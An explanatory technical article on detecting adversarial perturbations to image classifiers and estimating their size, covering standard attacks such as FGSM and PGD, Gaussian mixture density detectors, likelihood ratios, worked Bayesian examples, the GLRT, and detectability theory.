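# Detecting adversarial input perturbations and estimating their size with density models

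## Adversarial perturbations and the detection problem

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For instance, an image classifier might label a photograph of a whale "turtle" after a change no viewer would notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier.

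A defender can try to build a model that resists adversarial perturbations, or try to detect them. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) treats detection as a complement to resistance. Some detectors use probability densities, which describe where data tend to lie in the space of possible inputs. The defender fits one density to clean inputs and another to perturbed inputs, then checks which gives a new input the higher value. By fitting a separate density for each of several perturbation strengths, the defender can use the same comparison to estimate how strong a perturbation is.

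### The size of a change

To a classifier an image is a long list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a list of changes δ to the clean image x and submits x + δ. The length of δ depends on the norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the Lp distances in common use. L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. L∞ is the largest change to any single input value. L0 is the number of pixels changed, though the Lp formula covers it only by convention.

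Most budgets in this literature are L∞ budgets such as ε = 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this budget each value can change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The limit applies separately to each of a colour pixel's three values.

The norm used to measure a perturbation matters as much as the size reported. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. If every value moves by the full 8 levels, the change has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, about 1.74, yet hardly anyone can see the faint haze it produces. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white makes a dot that anyone can see, with an L2 length of only 1. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive.

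*MANI-Pure* (2025) uses typical budgets of 8/255 in L∞ on CIFAR-10, 4/255 in L∞ on the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.5 in L2 on both. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses budgets as small as 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, judged that changes to CIFAR-10 images become visible beyond 16/255, and that beyond 30/255 a person can no longer tell what the picture shows.

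*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can do damage. A linear model scores an input by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The largest single change stays at ε however big the image is, but the effect grows with n. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are all about equally large, random steps of ±ε shift the score by roughly εm√n, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 times less than the attack does. A detector therefore has to pick up a faint pattern whose length is no greater than that of harmless noise.

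### How attackers find the change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear argument to a neural network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L, a measure of the network's error on the true label y, with respect to the input, and then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

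This takes a single step. With ε = 0.1 it gave one CIFAR-10 network an error rate of 87%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α, usually from a random starting point. Whenever the result falls outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed point. In *MANI-Pure*'s set-up, ten steps of 0.007 could change a value by 0.07, more than twice the budget of 8/255, so the budget does limit the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that attackers who rely on gradients will rarely do much better.

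Minimum-distance attacks turn the problem around and look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, pretends that the classifier is linear near the current point, jumps to the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the label changes), and repeats until the label flips. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

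where f falls to zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the label that the attacker wants. A search over c finds the balance between a short change and a successful one. A further setting lets the attacker ask for a more confident mistake, usually at the price of a longer change.

FGSM and PGD limit the size of each perturbation to a fixed budget. Bouniot and colleagues treat that size as the same for every image, although clipping values to the valid range can leave some perturbations smaller than the budget. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations vary in size because some images lie closer to a decision boundary than others. They can also be far smaller. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, against 12% for FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images. A test of a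 size estimator therefore has one correct answer for a whole set of FGSM images, but a separate one for each DeepFool image.

### Densities and error rates

A probability density p(x) gives every possible input a non-negative number, and adding up (integrating) those numbers over a region gives the probability that an input falls there. A Gaussian mixture model builds the density as a weighted sum of K normal distributions:

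$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The weights π sum to 1, each μ is the centre of a cluster, and each Σ describes its spread and shape. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) gives each class one component, with its own mean and variance. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) notes that two simpler models, a single Gaussian and a kernel density estimate, are special cases of the mixture. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on every stored data point.

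The log-likelihood ratio compares two densities at the same input:

$$\Lambda(x) = \log p_{\text{perturbed}}(x) - \log p_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

A value of 0 means the two fit equally well. A value of 2 means the perturbed density is e² (about 7.4) times as high at that point.

Fitting only the clean density and flagging improbable inputs may not be enough. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains why this can fail in a related problem, detecting inputs of a kind absent from the training data. Ren and colleagues found in 2019 that the log-densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap, because background features of the data dominate them. Taking the ratio of this density to a second one, fitted to the background, separated the two groups much better. In adversarial detection, the second density describes perturbed inputs instead, but the same reasoning applies, because whatever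 makes an image improbable under both densities cancels out in the ratio.

All this assumes that clean and perturbed inputs follow different distributions. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that they must, since a classifier that does well on its training distribution would otherwise classify adversarial examples correctly too. This is true, but it only guarantees a difference on the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and a defender who could identify those inputs directly would have little need for a detector. Experiments are needed to determine whether the difference also appears in something easier to measure.

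A detector raises an alarm when its score, here Λ, exceeds a threshold. Suppose five clean inputs score −3, −2, −1, 0 and 2, and five perturbed ones score −1.5, 1, 3, 4 and 5. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags one clean input in five, a false-alarm rate of 20%, and four perturbed inputs in five, a detection rate of 80%. Raising the threshold to 2.5 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 60%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random perturbed input scores higher than a random clean one. Here the perturbed input scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

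*Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), like many papers, reports detection performance as an AUROC. This helps rank methods but can mislead about how useful they are, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that catching 70% of adversarial examples meant flagging 40% of clean images. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were adversarial, such a detector would raise 70 correct alarms and 3,960 false ones.

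Defenders tend to fix the false-alarm rate first. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, sets the threshold from clean data alone, for instance at the score that only 2% of clean images exceed, because nobody knows in advance what real attacks will look like. For the same reason, the detection rate is known only for attacks that someone has tried.

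### Three questions about one input

Papers on detection often conflate whether anyone perturbed an input, how large the perturbation was, and whether it changed the model's answer. These are separate questions, because a large perturbation can leave the answer unchanged and a small one can change it.

When an attack fails, the model still classifies the perturbed image correctly, so the image is not an adversarial example. Grosse and colleagues saw this in a classifier they trained with an extra "adversarial" class. When the classifier failed to flag an example because its perturbation was small, it often assigned the correct label anyway. Such misses do not harm the defender. Detectors can also raise an alarm without an attack, as Zhou and colleagues point out: their method tests for any departure from the clean distribution, so harmless shifts in the data can trigger it.

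The size of a perturbation alone does not determine whether it changes the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, where f(x) is the score and w is the weight vector. If that distance is 0.3, a perturbation of L2 length 0.2 cannot change the answer, whatever its direction. A perturbation of length 0.5 will change the answer if it points straight at the boundary, but not if it runs parallel to it. A defender who knows the distance can therefore rule out a change when the perturbation is shorter than that distance, but also needs the direction to tell whether a longer one changes the answer.

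An estimate of the perturbation's size gives the defender more information than an alarm alone. The simplest use is to reject inputs whose estimated perturbation exceeds some limit, or to pass them to a slower check. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a flagged set of queries could trigger other defences or go to a human inspector.

Estimates of perturbation size can also be used to clean more heavily perturbed inputs more strongly. Purification methods add random noise to mask the perturbation, then restore the image with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the amount of noise for each image using the score norm, which is the length of the gradient of the log-density at the input. In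 its PGD experiments on CIFAR-10, the score norm rose steadily as the perturbation budget increased from 0 to 8/255. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies a cruder version of the idea to speech recordings, using a detector to determine whether to clean them.

The defender could also keep several classifiers and choose among them. Bouniot and colleagues observed that some defended models are more robust to small perturbations and others to large ones, and concluded that testing at one fixed ε hides this difference. With a reliable size estimate, a defender could send each input to the model that does best at that size.

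### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little without knowing what the attacker knew. The 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. This is a fixed attack, but it can still be strong because the attacker may know every weight in the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector and its parameters, and searches for an input that fools both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, find inputs that fool it, and hope that they also fool the real detector. Attacks that use knowledge of the detector are called adaptive attacks.

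The usual terms from computer security don't fit this problem well. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little or none, and gray-box for anything in between. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) says that a white-box attacker also knows about any detector. Other papers use "white-box" for full access to the classifier only, and *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* has both a white-box and a "semi white-box" category. A high detection rate against "white-box PGD" may therefore have been measured on attacks made without knowledge of the detector.

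Carlini and Wagner regard withstanding a fixed attack as a minimum requirement, because a detector that fails against an attacker unaware of it will fail against all others. Passing this test is much less informative than failing it, and NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

Real attackers may not restrict themselves to norm-bounded perturbations. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than optimising a perturbation under a norm.

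## How mixture models detect a perturbation and estimate its size

To build a detector that also estimates size, the defender starts with a collection of clean inputs and runs a known attack on them at several budgets, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, to get one collection per size. The defender then fits a Gaussian mixture model to each collection and finds which fitted density best accounts for a new input. The mathematics is the same whether the models describe raw pixels or added features, which are quantities that the defender computes from the input, such as the activations of the classifier's hidden layers.

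Each collection should contain the same images, because otherwise the densities may reflect differences in what the images show as well as in perturbation size. If the goal is to estimate size, the defender should also keep the images on which the attack failed, since they are perturbed too. DeepFool and other minimum-distance attacks have no perturbation budget, so the defender has to measure the length of each perturbation and group the images by length.

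### Fitting the mixtures

If the defender knew which component of the mixture each input came from, fitting would be simple: take the mean and covariance of each group. Nobody knows this, so the usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the memberships and updating the components. The expectation step computes the probability that input $x_i$ came from component k, given the current parameters:

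$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

With two equally weighted components of variance 1, centred at 0 and 4, an input at 1 belongs to the component at 0 with probability 0.98. The maximisation step then re-estimates each component from all n inputs, counting each input in proportion to its membership:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_{ik}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{\sum_i r_{ik}\, x_i}{\sum_i r_{ik}}, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{\sum_i r_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top}{\sum_i r_{ik}}$$

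EM never lowers the likelihood of the data from one round to the next, but it can converge to a solution that is only locally best, so it's common to run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

The defender also has to choose the number of components K. More components almost always fit the training data better, so the likelihood alone is no guide. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each of the model's q free parameters, and the defender picks the K that makes it smallest:

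$$\mathrm{BIC} = q \log n - 2 \log \hat{L}$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the highest likelihood that EM found. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) used EM and BIC to fit a mixture to each class's hidden activations on clean images. They compared these mixtures with single Gaussians for each class, using either a separate covariance for each class or one shared by all classes. On the innermost of three layers in a network for handwritten digits, the AUROC against FGSM was 0.63 with the shared covariance and 0.92 with separate ones. The mixture also scored 0.92, so the extra components did not improve detection there. On the output layer, the mixture scored 0.87 and the single Gaussians with separate covariances scored 0.86.

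Extra components seem to matter more for raw pixels. In *Random Ensemble of Locally Optimum Detectors for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Goel and Moulin fitted mixtures to small patches of CIFAR-10 images. Mixtures with two or more components detected small perturbations much more often than a single Gaussian did. This may be because patches of sky and patches of sharp edges vary too differently for a single Gaussian to describe both.

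EM can also break down completely if a component centres on a single input and its variance shrinks towards zero. The density at that point then grows without limit, and so does the likelihood, even though the fit is worthless. The standard precaution is to add a small constant λ to the variance in every direction, which replaces $\Sigma_k$ with $\Sigma_k + \lambda I$, where I is the identity matrix.

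### From densities to a probability for each size

Let $p_0$ be the clean density, $p_j$ the density at perturbation size $\varepsilon_j$, and $\Lambda_j$ the log-likelihood ratio of $p_j$ to $p_0$. For a single known size, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test has a higher detection rate than a threshold on $\Lambda_j$ with the same false-alarm rate, provided that both densities are exactly right.

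To get from ratios to probabilities, the defender needs a prior: the share of inputs expected to be clean, $q_0$, and the share expected at each perturbation size, $q_j$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\varepsilon_j \mid x) = \frac{q_j\, e^{\Lambda_j(x)}}{q_0 + \sum_{i\geq 1} q_i\, e^{\Lambda_i(x)}}$$

The probability that the input is clean is $q_0$ divided by the same denominator. The defender can report the most probable size, which minimises the chance of naming the wrong one, or the mean size, which minimises the average squared error.

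*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) gives some idea of how much it helps to model attacked inputs as well as clean ones. The features are averages over random groups of 50 neurons in an image classifier. For each class and group, Fisher and colleagues fitted one normal distribution to clean images and another to images that an attack had moved into that class, then summed the log-likelihood ratios over 20 groups. With the Inception V3 classifier and an iterated version of FGSM, the summed ratio detected 98.7% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 94.0% for the clean density alone. Against PGD, the two detection rates were closer, at 98.6% and 97.4%.

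Part of this gain may have come from better features. Fisher and colleagues used attacked images to pick the groups of neurons that best separated clean images from attacked ones, which the clean-only version could not do because it had no attacked images. They also trained and tested each detector on the same attack. A density fitted to PGD images describes the effects of PGD, and another attack with the same budget may have different effects.

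Even perfectly fitted densities do little to distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones where the two overlap. In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, adversarial examples formed their own clusters in the last layer of a digit classifier, but each cluster overlapped the clean cluster for the attacker's target class. The paper's method retrains the network to separate the adversarial clusters from the clean ones.

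### A worked example

Suppose a feature has variance 1 and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 on clean inputs, mean 2 under an attack at ε = 4/255 and mean 4 under an attack at 8/255. The defender expects 90% of inputs to be clean and 5% to come from each attack. For this feature the two log-likelihood ratios are straight lines:

$$\Lambda_{4/255}(x) = 2x - 2, \qquad \Lambda_{8/255}(x) = 4x - 8$$

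If the next value is 3, both log ratios equal 4, so each attack density is about 55 times as high as the clean one. Multiplying the three densities by their priors gives 0.9 × 0.0044 = 0.0040 for clean and 0.05 × 0.242 = 0.0121 for each attack. Dividing by the total, 0.0282, gives a probability of 0.14 for clean and 0.43 for each attack size. The mean size is 0.43 × 4/255 + 0.43 × 8/255, or about 5.2/255. If the defender already knows that someone attacked the input, the clean case has probability zero and the mean is 6/255.

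| Observed value | P(clean) | P(4/255) | P(8/255) | Mean size | Mean size, given an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.2/255 | 4.1/255 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.4/255 | 4.5/255 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 5.2/255 | 6.0/255 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.5/255 | 7.5/255 |

Both ratios rise with x, so the detector can flag an input whenever this feature exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.645 flags only 5% of clean inputs, but 64% of inputs perturbed by the weaker attack and 99% of those perturbed by the stronger one.

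Estimating the size of a perturbation is harder than detecting one. The most probable label is "clean" for values below 2.45, 4/255 for values from 2.45 to 3, and 8/255 for values above 3. This rule labels 67% of inputs attacked at 4/255 as clean, only 17% as 4/255 and 16% as 8/255. It correctly labels 84% of inputs attacked at 8/255. If the defender knows that an attack took place and only has to choose between the two sizes, the choice is correct 84% of the time for both.

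The answer also depends on the prior, which is mostly guesswork because the defender doesn't know how often attacks occur. If the defender expects only 0.05% of inputs to come from each attack, the same observed value of 3 gives a 95% probability that the input is clean. The likelihood ratios haven't changed, so the detector still ranks inputs in the same order, but a probability such as "43% likely to be 8/255" is only as reliable as the prior.

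Bayes' rule also can't identify a size that isn't on the list. If an attack at 16/255 moves the feature to 8, the calculation gives 8/255 a probability above 99.99%, because 8/255 fits far better than the other two options. A defender can guard against this by also checking whether the density for the chosen size is unusually low at that point. Sizes between the listed ones cause less trouble, because the mean can fall between them.

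With several features, the defender can model them jointly or treat them as independent and add up their log-ratios, as Fisher and colleagues do. Adding is much easier, but it counts shared evidence more than once. If a second feature were an exact copy of the one in the example, the log-ratios at 3 would add up to 8 instead of 4, and the probability that the input is clean would fall from 14% to 0.3%, although the defender would have learned nothing new. Fisher and colleagues argue that their groups are almost independent within a class, because each one averages neurons from different parts of the network.

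### When the perturbation is random noise

With a strong enough assumption about the perturbation, the defender can do without attacked data. Suppose the perturbation is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, and is independent of the input. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, and their variances add. Every component of the clean mixture therefore keeps its weight and centre, and its covariance gains σ²I:

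$$p_\sigma(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k,\, \Sigma_k + \sigma^2 I)$$

This gives a density for every noise level, so the defender no longer needs a list of sizes. For a new input, the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ² is the value that maximizes $p_\sigma(x)$, which the defender can find with a one-dimensional search.

The case of a single Gaussian shows what the search is doing. Let $v_i$ be the clean variance along the i-th principal axis of the data, and $z_i$ the input's distance from the mean along that axis. Unless the best value is zero, the estimate solves

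$$\sum_i \frac{z_i^2 - v_i - \sigma^2}{(v_i + \sigma^2)^2} = 0$$

The estimate of σ² is a weighted average of the excess $z_i^2 - v_i$, with the most weight on the axes with the least clean variance. If there are 100 axes with a clean variance of 1 each and the average squared distance is 1.25, the estimate is σ² = 0.25, or σ = 0.5. The average squared distance has a standard deviation of about 0.14 across clean inputs, so an excess of 0.25 would be weak evidence of noise. With 10,000 axes the standard deviation would be only 0.014, and the same excess would be unmistakable.

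For small σ², the log-likelihood ratio between the noisy and clean densities is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left( \|\nabla \log p_0(x)\|_2^2 + \nabla^2 \log p_0(x) \right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared score norm. The second measures the curvature of the log-density, which is the same everywhere for a single Gaussian. In that case, the score norm contains all the information about weak noise that the defender can get from the input.

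Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d values has an L2 length of about σ√d. The estimate is much less informative about the L∞ size. If σ is 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has about the same L2 length as an FGSM perturbation with ε = 8/255, but its largest change to any one value is usually more than three times as large.

Real attacks break the independence assumption because they compute the perturbation from the input. The covariance of x + δ is then

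$$\mathrm{Cov}(x) + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta) + \mathrm{Cov}(x, \delta) + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta, x)$$

and the last two terms can be negative. FGSM against a linear classifier with two classes is an example. The attack pushes every input towards the opposite class. Suppose the classes are equally common and have means of 2 and −2 along the direction of the weights, with variance 1 within each class, so that the overall variance is 5. If the attack moves every input by 0.5, the means become 1.5 and −1.5, and the overall variance falls to 3.25. Independent noise can only raise the variance, so a single Gaussian with added noise fits these data best at σ² = 0, meaning no perturbation at all.

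A mixture with one component per class does better here because each input now lies further, on average, from the centre of its own class. But it still spreads the extra variance evenly around that centre, although every input has moved in the same direction. An attacker who chooses each change according to the sample can leave the distribution unchanged. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (2024) constructs such changes, each equal to −a, 0 or a, that keep normally distributed data exactly normal.

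*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025) assumes that clean and adversarial data are both Gaussian, and concludes that the adversarial noise, which is the difference between them, must be Gaussian too. This doesn't follow unless the two are jointly Gaussian. An FGSM perturbation, for example, changes each value by exactly +ε or −ε (apart from clipping), so its values don't follow a Gaussian distribution. The assumption may still be good enough for generating training examples, but it is a poor basis for estimating size precisely. Fitting a separate mixture to attacked data avoids the problem because that mixture models the perturbed inputs directly, however the attacker produced them.

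### Why small changes can stand out

If an attacker moves an input by 8/255, or about 0.03, along an axis where clean inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the move is lost in ordinary variation. Along an axis where the standard deviation is 0.01, it is a shift of three standard deviations. In general, what matters to a Gaussian density is the Mahalanobis length of the perturbation, which divides each part of the change by how much clean data vary in that direction:

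$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$$

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so natural images contain many directions with little variance. If two pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, raising both by 0.1 is a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 has the same L2 length but is a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, because the difference between the two pixels varies so little. A classifier's gradient does not account for this, and a fixed attack often changes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions.

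The same inverse covariance appears when the defender knows roughly what pattern to look for. Goel and Moulin (2020), in *Locally Optimal Detection of Stochastic Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, study patterns that an attacker computes once and adds to every image to steer the classifier towards a chosen class. Such a pattern really is independent of the input. If the attacker draws a pattern h at random and adds εh, the perturbed density is the average of $p_0(x - \varepsilon h)$ over the possible patterns. Expanding this for small ε gives

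$$\Lambda(x) \approx -\varepsilon\, \bar{h}^\top \nabla \log p_0(x)$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean pattern. For a Gaussian this equals $\varepsilon\, \bar{h}^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$. The detector subtracts the average image, rescales the result so that directions with little variance count for more, and measures how well it lines up with the expected pattern. Since the defender doesn't know which class the attacker wants, it repeats this for every class and keeps the highest score.

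Detecting a perturbation and estimating its size both require a reliable covariance matrix, which is hard to get in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the full covariance matrix of one component has about 4.7 million separate entries to estimate from 50,000 training images. If there are fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated matrix is singular, meaning it has zero variance in some directions, and the density does not exist. Ahuja and colleagues point out that mixtures make this worse because every component of every class needs its own matrix.

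Having more samples than dimensions is not enough either. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, and the defender has 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions. The smallest variance in the estimated covariance matrix will be about 0.09. A new clean input will typically appear more than three standard deviations from the mean in that direction, only because the estimate is wrong. The defender's estimates are therefore least accurate in the directions that should best expose small perturbations.

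Every remedy reduces sensitivity. Adding λI to the covariance has the same effect on the density as adding independent noise with variance λ to the clean data, so perturbations much weaker than that noise become hard to detect. Ahuja and colleagues instead averaged neighbouring activations and applied principal component analysis, keeping the directions that held 99.5% of the variance. This cut the number of dimensions by up to 90%. The discarded directions have the least variance, so a small change along them would stand out most if the defender could estimate them well.

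Another option is to model small pieces of the image. Goel and Moulin cut greyscale images into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and treated all the tiles as independent draws from one Gaussian, whose covariance has only 2,080 distinct entries. The model therefore cannot represent any relation between tiles. In their earlier work with mixtures, smaller patches had detected perturbations better, which they attributed to more accurate estimates. They then adjusted the mean and covariance by training on labelled clean and perturbed images, so the final detector is closer to an ordinary classifier than to a comparison of two fitted densities. *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses the same kind of Gaussian to approximate the true density, because the gradient of the true log-density is usually unknown. Such an approximation can work well against fixed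 attacks, but Goel (2022), in *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations*, also built patterns designed to evade the detector, and they succeeded.

Researchers disagree about whether to estimate densities at all. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) argues that even diffusion models can get the density of clean images wrong, and that directly measuring the discrepancy between two sets of inputs is easier. Simple Gaussians are still used, however. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes a baseline detector that fits one Gaussian per class to hidden features and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

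### Treating the perturbation as an unknown parameter

The approaches so far give the perturbation a distribution. Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, assume only a limit on its size, and look for the particular perturbation that would best explain the input. Their aim is to recover the correct class despite the attack, rather than to raise an alarm. In their model, an input from class k is the class mean plus a perturbation e plus white Gaussian noise N:

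$$X = \mu_k + e + N, \qquad \|e\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT) finds the best perturbation for each class separately, then picks the class with the highest resulting likelihood. With white noise, the highest likelihood means the smallest squared distance, so the perturbation should cancel as much of the residual $X - \mu_k$ as the limit allows. Each value can be handled on its own. If the residual lies between −ε and ε, the perturbation cancels it completely, and otherwise it goes as far as the limit:

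$$\hat{e}_k = \mathrm{clip}(X - \mu_k,\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon), \qquad C_k = \|X - \mu_k - \hat{e}_k\|_2^2$$

The test chooses the class with the lowest cost $C_k$. This amounts to classifying by the nearest class mean, except that differences of up to ε in any value add nothing to $C_k$.

One of their examples has ten values, ε = 1, and two classes with means μ and −μ, where μ is 2 in the first value and 0.5 in the other nine. Without noise, an input from class μ equals μ, and an attacker who lowers every value by 1 changes it to 1 followed by nine values of −0.5. The squared distance is now 10 to the correct mean and 9 to the wrong one, so a classifier that ignores the attack picks the wrong class. The GLRT compares the squared distances that remain after subtracting the perturbation that best fits each class. For the correct class, a perturbation within the limit accounts for the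 whole difference and leaves 0. The input differs from the wrong mean by 3 in the first value, and the perturbation can account for only 1 of that, which leaves a squared distance of 4, so the GLRT picks the correct class.

The natural benchmark is the minimax rule, which minimises the error under the worst attack within the limit. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived it for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and opposite means. With white noise and an L∞ limit, the rule ignores every value where the class mean is smaller than ε, because the attacker could flip the mean's sign. It weights each of the other values by how far its mean exceeds ε. In the example above, it uses only the first value.

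Puranik and colleagues show that when the noise is weak compared with the signal, the GLRT performs about as well as the minimax rule under the worst-case attack. That attack moves every value by the full ε towards the other class. *Adversarially Robust Classification Based on GLRT*, by Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, gave only numerical evidence that no attack is worse for the GLRT. The longer paper proves this for two classes, even when the attacker can see the noise. As the noise vanishes, the GLRT's error goes to zero if ε is below the largest entry of μ, which is 2 in the example. For the classifier that ignores attacks, ε must be below $\|\mu\|_2^2 / \|\mu\|_1$, which is 0.96.

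The GLRT does better than the minimax rule when the attack is weaker than the limit. Another example has 20 values and noise of variance 1, with a class mean of 1.1 in two values and 0.9 in the other 18. With ε = 1, the minimax rule discards those 18 values. Without an attack, it misclassifies about 6% of inputs, compared with about 0.002% for the classifier that ignores attacks. In simulations, the GLRT did better than the minimax rule against weaker attacks because it can still use the 18 values. However, the example favours the GLRT, and against the full attack even the minimax rule misclassifies 44% of inputs, which is little better than guessing.

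The GLRT also works unchanged for any number of classes, whereas nobody has a general minimax rule for more than two. But Puranik and colleagues tested it only on synthetic Gaussian data with known class means, so their results don't show how well it would work on images.

The clipped residual is a poor estimate of a perturbation's size because it counts noise as part of the perturbation, up to the limit. In the ten-value example, Puranik and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a clean input, the estimated perturbation is the noise clipped at 1. Its largest entry exceeds 0.9 in magnitude for about half of all clean inputs, so a defender who took the estimate at face value would conclude that these inputs had been attacked at almost full strength.

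Running the test at several limits and keeping the best fit does not reveal the size of a perturbation. Every perturbation allowed at a limit of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the larger limit always fits at least as well, even on clean data. To estimate size from these fits, the defender has to add a penalty or a prior that makes large perturbations less plausible than small ones.

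## Theorems on which perturbation sizes can be detected

Every fitted density has errors that limit what a detector can find. Several theorems instead assume that the defender knows the clean density exactly, and give the size a perturbation must reach before some test can reliably detect it. Most take the clean input X to be n independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so perturbation sizes are measured in standard deviations. The detectable size depends heavily on whether the adversary has to choose the perturbation before seeing the input.

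### Choosing before or after seeing the input

Suppose an adversary adds r to some of an input's n values and subtracts r from the rest, using a pattern of signs fixed in advance. A defender who knows the pattern can multiply each value by the corresponding sign in the pattern and add up the results. The sum averages 0 for clean inputs and nr for perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of √n in both cases. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, r = 0.046 is enough to keep the rates of false alarms and misses at 10% each.

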